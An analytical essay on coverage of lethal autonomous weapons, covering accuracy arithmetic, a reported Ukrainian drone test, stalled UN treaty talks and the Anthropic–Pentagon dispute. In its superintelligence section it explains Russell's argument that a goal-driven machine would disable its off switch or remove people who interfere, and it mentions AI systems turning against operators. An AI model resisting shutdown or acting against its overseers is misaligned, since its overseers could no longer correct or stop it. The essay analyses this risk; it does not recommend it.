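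Russell described a compromise aimed more directly at the major powers. In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited advocates and opponents of the weapons to his house in Boston. After making no progress for a while, they considered banning only small weapons by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Such a rule would outlaw the swarms Russell feared most and let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. He thought it better than nothing, but it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep testing the limit.

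### How accurate the weapons are

Kallenborn told Adam that accuracy depends heavily on the sensor. A weapon that homes in on powerful radar signals works fairly well, because "a little kid walking down the street" does not carry a high-powered radar. Weapons that rely on cameras are much more prone to error. Algorithms have beaten human experts in annual image-recognition tests for almost a decade, but small alterations to an image can still fool them, as with Sharkey's stop signs. Infantry don't emit radar, so weapons that target them, which worry campaigners most, are the most likely to need a camera.

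Armies have also had doubts about autonomous weapons. In 2007 the British military hastily redesigned its autonomous Brimstone missile for Afghanistan because it feared the missile might mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a truckload of insurgents.

There is hardly any public data from real battlefields. In September 2023 a British parliamentary inquiry asked Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of the UK's Strategic Command, about AI weapons. He said only that the military was running studies to compare autonomous with non-autonomous systems. Publishing such studies would do more to settle this dispute than more argument, provided the tests included civilians, enemy deception and a human crew facing the same targets. Good results for radar-seeking weapons would not carry over to weapons that target people.

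Russell came to think that both sides had overemphasized accuracy. When Human Rights Watch recruited him in 2013, its letter raised the possibility of robots shooting children playing with toy guns. That concern invites the reply American and British delegations generally gave in Geneva, that automated targeting would improve "speed, precision, and accuracy". If the machines become more accurate, campaigners lose this argument, even if the weapons have become more dangerous in other ways.

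He also noted that armies can tolerate a good deal of error. A weapon that works 80% of the time is adequate by military standards, and a commander who needs more certainty can send three. If the weapons fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

Suppose, however, that every failure means hitting the wrong thing. The chance of at least one wrong hit is then

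1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%,

compared with 20% for a single weapon. The commander's problem is solved and the civilians' problem is worse.

Frequency of use matters in the same way. If autonomy halved civilian deaths per strike but armies made three times as many strikes, the civilian death toll would rise by half. So accuracy trials could prove Arkin right about individual strikes without showing that the weapons save lives over a whole war. Russell seems right about this, though I think the toy guns are more persuasive because they are easier to picture than a calculation.

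### The reported test in Ukraine

The best-known claim of autonomous killing comes from a Ukrainian drone maker. Matthew Sparkes reported it on June 10, 2026, in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of Aero Center, said a unit had sent ten quadcopters three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After about ten minutes, the quadcopters switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found, with no radio link or video. Human operators then inspected the area by drone and found that the dead and destroyed included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Mako dates the test to around mid-2024.

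The evidence is thin. No footage shows the strikes, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment. Kokhanovskyy was not there, according to Glavnoe.in.ua, a Ukrainian news site. He also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. Ukraine's rules require a person to verify a target before a strike, and he would "love to operate without that restriction". Still, the account is technically plausible, and an industry insider has little obvious reason to invent a test that his own government's rules forbid.

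The test is no evidence that machines can tell soldiers from civilians, even if the report of it is true in every detail, because the drones didn't have to make that distinction. It is also a poor example of the accountability gap. Defenders of the weapons argue that the existing categories of criminal intent and criminal negligence are enough, and here the people who launched the drones expected everything in the area to die. Blame is harder to assign when an operator reasonably expects a weapon to spare civilians and it doesn't. Bonnie Docherty, the Harvard lawyer, told Adam it would arguably be unfair to hold that operator responsible.

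It may not have been the first such attack. A 2021 UN report said Turkish Kargu drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell treats this as autonomous killing, while Adam calls it a rumour. In 2024 Russell told Adam it was "pretty well accepted" that Ukraine had moved to fully autonomous weapons because of jamming. That seems too strong for the war as a whole. Kokhanovskyy said the test was never repeated on a wider scale, and SOFX reports that most military drones remain under human control even when AI helps to steer or aim them. The Decoder describes how Ukraine captured a Russian position with ground robots and drones and no infantry, but warns that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that one academic who spoke to New Scientist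 concluded the test must have shown that keeping humans involved works better militarily. But officials at the same press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

### What an inspector could check

One obstacle to a treaty is that lethal autonomous weapons have a dozen or more official definitions. Germany's requires the weapon to be self-aware, and Russell joked to Adam that such a weapon would have to wake up one morning and choose to attack Russia. Diplomats could agree on better wording, but compliance would still be difficult to verify.

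Nuclear inspectors can visit sites and audit material. But Kallenborn pointed out that an army could make a piloted weapon autonomous by changing "a couple lines of code", or remove the code before an inspection and put it back afterwards. Marijan had made a similar point, citing a few lines of code and new sensors. Kallenborn proposed inspecting weapons after use instead, since armies will shoot down or capture some of them and can then read the software.

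This would catch some violations, but a drone that explodes may leave little software to examine. Mako notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Some systems let the user switch between autonomous and human-assisted modes, so finding the autonomous code would not prove that anyone had used it. The enemy is also usually the one who captures the weapon, and other governments might not accept its word.

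Russell proposes allowing "no communication between the on-board computing and the firing circuit". The computer could fly the drone and find a target, but only a remote operator could fire. An inspector could then examine the wiring, which is harder to change overnight than code. This separation would also remove much of the reason for having autonomous weapons, because a jammed drone could no longer attack. Armies that want autonomy to beat jamming are unlikely to accept that, and I suspect this is a bigger obstacle than the dozen definitions. A practical trial, in which engineers secretly tried to make the weapons autonomous again and inspectors tried to catch them, would at least show whether the idea works.

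### The deadline of 2026

When Adam wrote in April 2024, a treaty looked closer than it had for years. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had said he wanted a ban on weapons that operate without human oversight in place by 2026. That December, a resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda. Docherty, who had a key role in negotiating the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, thought a treaty might be possible in three years and said negotiations move relatively quickly once they start.

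Negotiations at the CCW have still not started. In September 2026 its expert group adopted a report that Magnus Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, called heavily watered down. The next chance to open negotiations was the review conference in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed doing so, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that some 100 states supported binding rules. The US, Russia and Israel were opposed.

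Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that most states initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate" an "instrument" that included prohibitions and restrictions, without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to that wording too. By 3:30, the text no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

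ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the final agreement was to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Even that is generous, because the conference also missed Guterres's 2026 deadline, which ABC News describes as a deadline for launching negotiations, an easier goal than having a ban in place.

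Docherty's three years end in spring 2027. The CCW cannot realistically meet that date, and negotiators working elsewhere would have to move extraordinarily fast. It remains untested whether such negotiations go quickly once they begin. Løvold now expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the CCW.

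## How the coverage connected these weapons to wider AI risk

A treaty restrains governments and armies, so it is suited to a danger that comes from people. Some of Scientific American's coverage hinted at another danger, that AI might escape human control altogether. The magazine's writers disagreed about how closely autonomous weapons were connected to this danger.

### The Terminator comparison

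Both Scientific American editorials referred to *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots to kill the survivors. In 2010 the editors warned of androids that kill "on their own accord (shades of Terminator)". In 2019 the editors wrote that a killer robot would be "a trained assassin", much like Arnold Schwarzenegger's character, and that such weapons could lead to some of the bleakest scenarios in which AI "runs amok".

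Two scientists campaigning for a treaty rejected the comparison with *The Terminator*. Sharkey wrote in a 2020 Scientific American feature that autonomous weapons are tanks, planes, ships and submarines under computer control, not self-aware humanoids "conspiring to take over." On the magazine's podcast, Intagliata played the film's line "I'll be back" and followed it with Toby Walsh saying, "We are not talking about Terminator." Walsh was worried about much simpler technologies, many of them already in development.

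The coverage distinguished two kinds of harm. A dictator who sends drones to kill protesters is misusing AI, while a drone that mistakes a school bus for an army truck is making an error. Neither machine has an aim beyond the task people gave it. Some AI researchers also fear a system that pursues an aim its makers never intended and resists being stopped. A treaty could make drones harder for the dictator to get, and better testing might prevent the drone's error. Neither would do much about a capable system working against its own operators, and such a system might not need a purpose-built weapon.

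The 2019 comparison is more accurate than it looks, because the assassin in the film carries out a mission from Skynet, and it is Skynet that turned on its makers. A weapon can be a good assassin without having aims of its own. But "runs amok" suggests a rebellion, and the editors never explained how one would happen. Their arguments were about mistakes, blame and terrorists, all of which apply even to perfectly obedient machines.

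Years earlier, Greenemeier wrote in a Scientific American blog post that robots at war bring to mind the Terminator films and "technology run amuck", but reported that Singer ended his talk by insisting that people are responsible for where the technology goes.

### Nuclear launch decisions

Sharkey thought that simple machines could lead to a catastrophe. His example was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre in 1983. The computer there reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov decided not to trust it and reported the warning as a false alarm, though he could not be certain. Soviet satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile engines. Sharkey concluded that "given those inputs, an autonomous system would have decided to fire".

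Sharkey offered no evidence for this, and whether it is true depends on what the imagined system controls. In Sharkey's account, Petrov reported on the warning but did not decide whether to launch. A machine that took over only his job would have passed on the false alarm, and people would still have had to decide. For Sharkey to be right, the machine must also control the missiles and follow a rule to fire on a satellite warning alone. A machine that needed radar to confirm the launches, or that ignored attacks by fewer than 50 missiles, would not have fired.

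Such rules would not make the machine safe, because its designers would need to foresee something as odd as sunlight on clouds, and a rule that dismisses five false missiles would also dismiss five real ones. Petrov could doubt his computer without anyone having planned for it. But he is famous because he was right, and the crew of the USS Vincennes, also under pressure, shot down an airliner. Petrov's case is evidence that a person can catch a machine's error, but it doesn't show how often people do.

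Governments disagree least about human control when it comes to nuclear weapons. In Adam's report in Scientific American, Russell said that even countries generally opposed to controls on autonomous weapons, including the US and China, had indicated that autonomous systems should play no part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. That is much weaker than a treaty, and Russia seems more guarded. Adam reports that Moscow is widely thought to have revived Perimetr, a Cold War programme that could in theory launch a first strike on the West with no human oversight. Perimetr is usually described as a "dead hand" for retaliating after an attack has killed Russia's leaders, so "first" is an odd word for Adam to use. A retaliatory system could still act on a false warning, which is the danger Petrov's story illustrates.

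Tamlyn Hunt's 2024 opinion piece in Scientific American is about weapons throughout. Hunt asked whether the world was heading for the future shown in *The Terminator* and answered, "Well, yes, it's happening now." Hunt cited the growing autonomy of drones in Ukraine and Israel's alleged use of AI to pick thousands of targets in Gaza, often with little human supervision. Both examples involve armies using new tools, and neither suggests a machine with its own aims.

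Hunt makes a better argument about time. Former US senator Sam Nunn and colleagues had proposed giving leaders longer to decide in a nuclear crisis, and warned that AI could dangerously shorten that time. But the Pentagon was promoting AI as a way to decide faster. Hunt also asked Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which had written a report on AI safety for the State Department, about the problem. Harris did not see AI control of nuclear launches as a near-term threat, and thought governments were less likely to give AI control of nuclear weapons than of conventional ones. But he acknowledged a possible motive for doing so. If enemies spread many convincing AI-generated falsehoods during a crisis, leaders may think an AI system is better than they are at telling what is real.

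Hunt added that nobody can know in advance how a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will respond in a given situation. That is a good reason not to connect one to a missile, though the essay gives no evidence that any government has done so. Hunt wanted "robust laws" to keep people in nuclear decisions but did not say what the laws should require. A rule that a person must press the button would be easy to write, but it would not give that person the extra time or more reliable warning that Petrov needed.

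### The same people on superintelligence

Some campaigners against autonomous weapons also appeared in the magazine warning about machines smarter than humans, which may be one reason its coverage linked the two subjects. *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, a late 2015 *Scientific American* column also titled *Robots Rising*, is mainly about Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. Tegmark worried that a smart enough AI could repeatedly improve its own software and quickly surpass people. He also warned that machines might obey too literally. For example, a passenger who tells a super-intelligent car to reach the airport as fast as possible will arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

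The column mentions weapons in one paragraph, between the example of the uncooperative car and a paragraph about jobs. The columnist moves on from the car with the sentence "But there are bigger dangers", then brings up the institute's 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons and calls the weapons "a terrorist's dream". A reader could easily take them for a more advanced case of the car's failure to cooperate, but a terrorist's drones would be dangerous because they would do what the terrorist wanted.

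Russell's June 2016 article for Scientific American, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, discusses wider AI risk without mentioning autonomous weapons or a ban, although he had addressed the Geneva talks the year before. The only killer robots it mentions are Hollywood's, and Russell called the idea that spontaneously evil machine consciousness would drive armies of them "just silly".

Russell's own fear is that a machine will pursue the wrong purpose very effectively, which requires neither evil nor consciousness. A robot whose sole purpose is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so disabling the switch would help it succeed, as would getting rid of anyone who might interfere. Staying switched on becomes a goal even though nobody programmed it as one. Sharkey's point that weapons are not self-aware therefore does not address Russell's fear.

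Russell proposed that machines should aim only to realise human values, start out uncertain what those values are, and learn about them from people's choices. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone, as some invented numbers show. Say an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the robot's owner and a 40% chance of costing 10. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

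If the owner can tell which case it is, and will switch the robot off in the bad one, then letting the owner decide is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

A robot certain that its action was good would see no benefit in the switch. The example also assumes that the owner judges correctly, but Russell conceded that real people are irrational, inconsistent and sometimes "just plain evil".

This remedy is not much use against autonomous weapons. An army building a drone swarm wants it to serve one side, not human values in general, and jamming can cut the link to any off switch. Better control over machines' goals could even make a massacre easier, since the swarm would follow orders more reliably. Russell was right to treat the weapons as a separate problem with its own solution.

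### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the magazine covered a case in which autonomous weapons and wider AI risk were harder to separate. Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model that can summarise documents, write code and operate a computer, was running on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Béchard's February report, Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that AI be available for "all lawful purposes".

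The Pentagon's phrase places only a loose limit on weapons, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons and neither does the Pentagon's own directive. Anthropic was trying to use a contract to impose a restriction that governments had not managed to make law.

The dispute intensified after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela on January 3. Béchard cites press reports that the forces used Claude in the raid through the defence contractor Palantir. The reports also said that an Anthropic executive alarmed the Pentagon by asking Palantir about it. Anthropic denied that the question was meant to signal disapproval.

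Asaro told Béchard that he was also worried about AI targeting support, software that proposes targets for a person to approve. His examples were Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has reportedly used to generate huge target lists. Since a person approves each strike, such software "falls outside the narrow strict definition" of an autonomous weapon. Asaro accepted that campaigners get the supervision they want if that person really decides, but he worried about how carefully anyone checks the list. According to Adam's report, Israel's military denies using AI that "identifies terrorist operatives".

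Sharkey's rule is that people need at least a minute to weigh a decision properly. An officer who must review 500 proposed targets in an unbroken eight-hour shift has about 58 seconds for each. The system would fail Sharkey's test even though a human approved every strike. A treaty limited to weapons that fire by themselves would not cover this practice, but a requirement of meaningful human control might.

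Béchard asked whether Claude could be doing something similar, analyzing intelligence to the point where it was helping to choose targets. Scientific American's later report *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* gives a partial answer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and that it had no connection to anything that could carry out a weapon command. Her account rules out Claude firing a weapon, but not helping to draw up a list of targets. Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford pointed to reports that the Pentagon relied extensively on Claude in its war with Iran.

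Kahn also studies automation bias, people's tendency to delegate too much to machines. She expected it to get slightly worse when the Pentagon replaced Claude, because staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Emelia Probasco, a colleague of Kahn's at Georgetown, objected to treating safety and national security as a choice. "How about we have safety and national security?" she asked Béchard. Her argument is persuasive for weapons, since an army gains little from a drone that hits the wrong people. It is harder to apply to surveillance, because a system that tracked everyone might well catch more spies, and the objection to it is that Americans have a right not to live under it.

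### The blacklisting and the court cases

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage military systems, or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

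As the court describes it, Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet operate them reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A more reliable model might remove that objection, but not Asaro's moral one. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were only contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have had trouble detecting a breach, much as arms inspectors would.

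Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He has a fair point, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But a company that declines to sell something has no veto over a customer with other suppliers. Within hours of the formal blacklisting, according to Scientific American's March report, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. It then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff.

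Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had emailed Anthropic's chief executive on March 4 to say "we are very close here", two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat. Lin threw out the designation before her and the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

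The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The fear is therefore more plausible for future versions, which Anthropic would train, though the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

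Both cases depended partly on how far anyone can trust an AI model, though neither court was asked to decide whether machines should choose whom to kill. Lin treated it as undisputed that models like Claude can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. This is a milder, present-day version of the problem in Russell's essay. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the appeals judges suggested at a May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were together enough to justify the designation. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. If unpredictability is a reason to keep Claude off military networks, it is a stronger reason not to let any company's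 model select targets by itself.

Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the Pentagon had nearly finished the switch. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argued on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. For now, the surviving designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.
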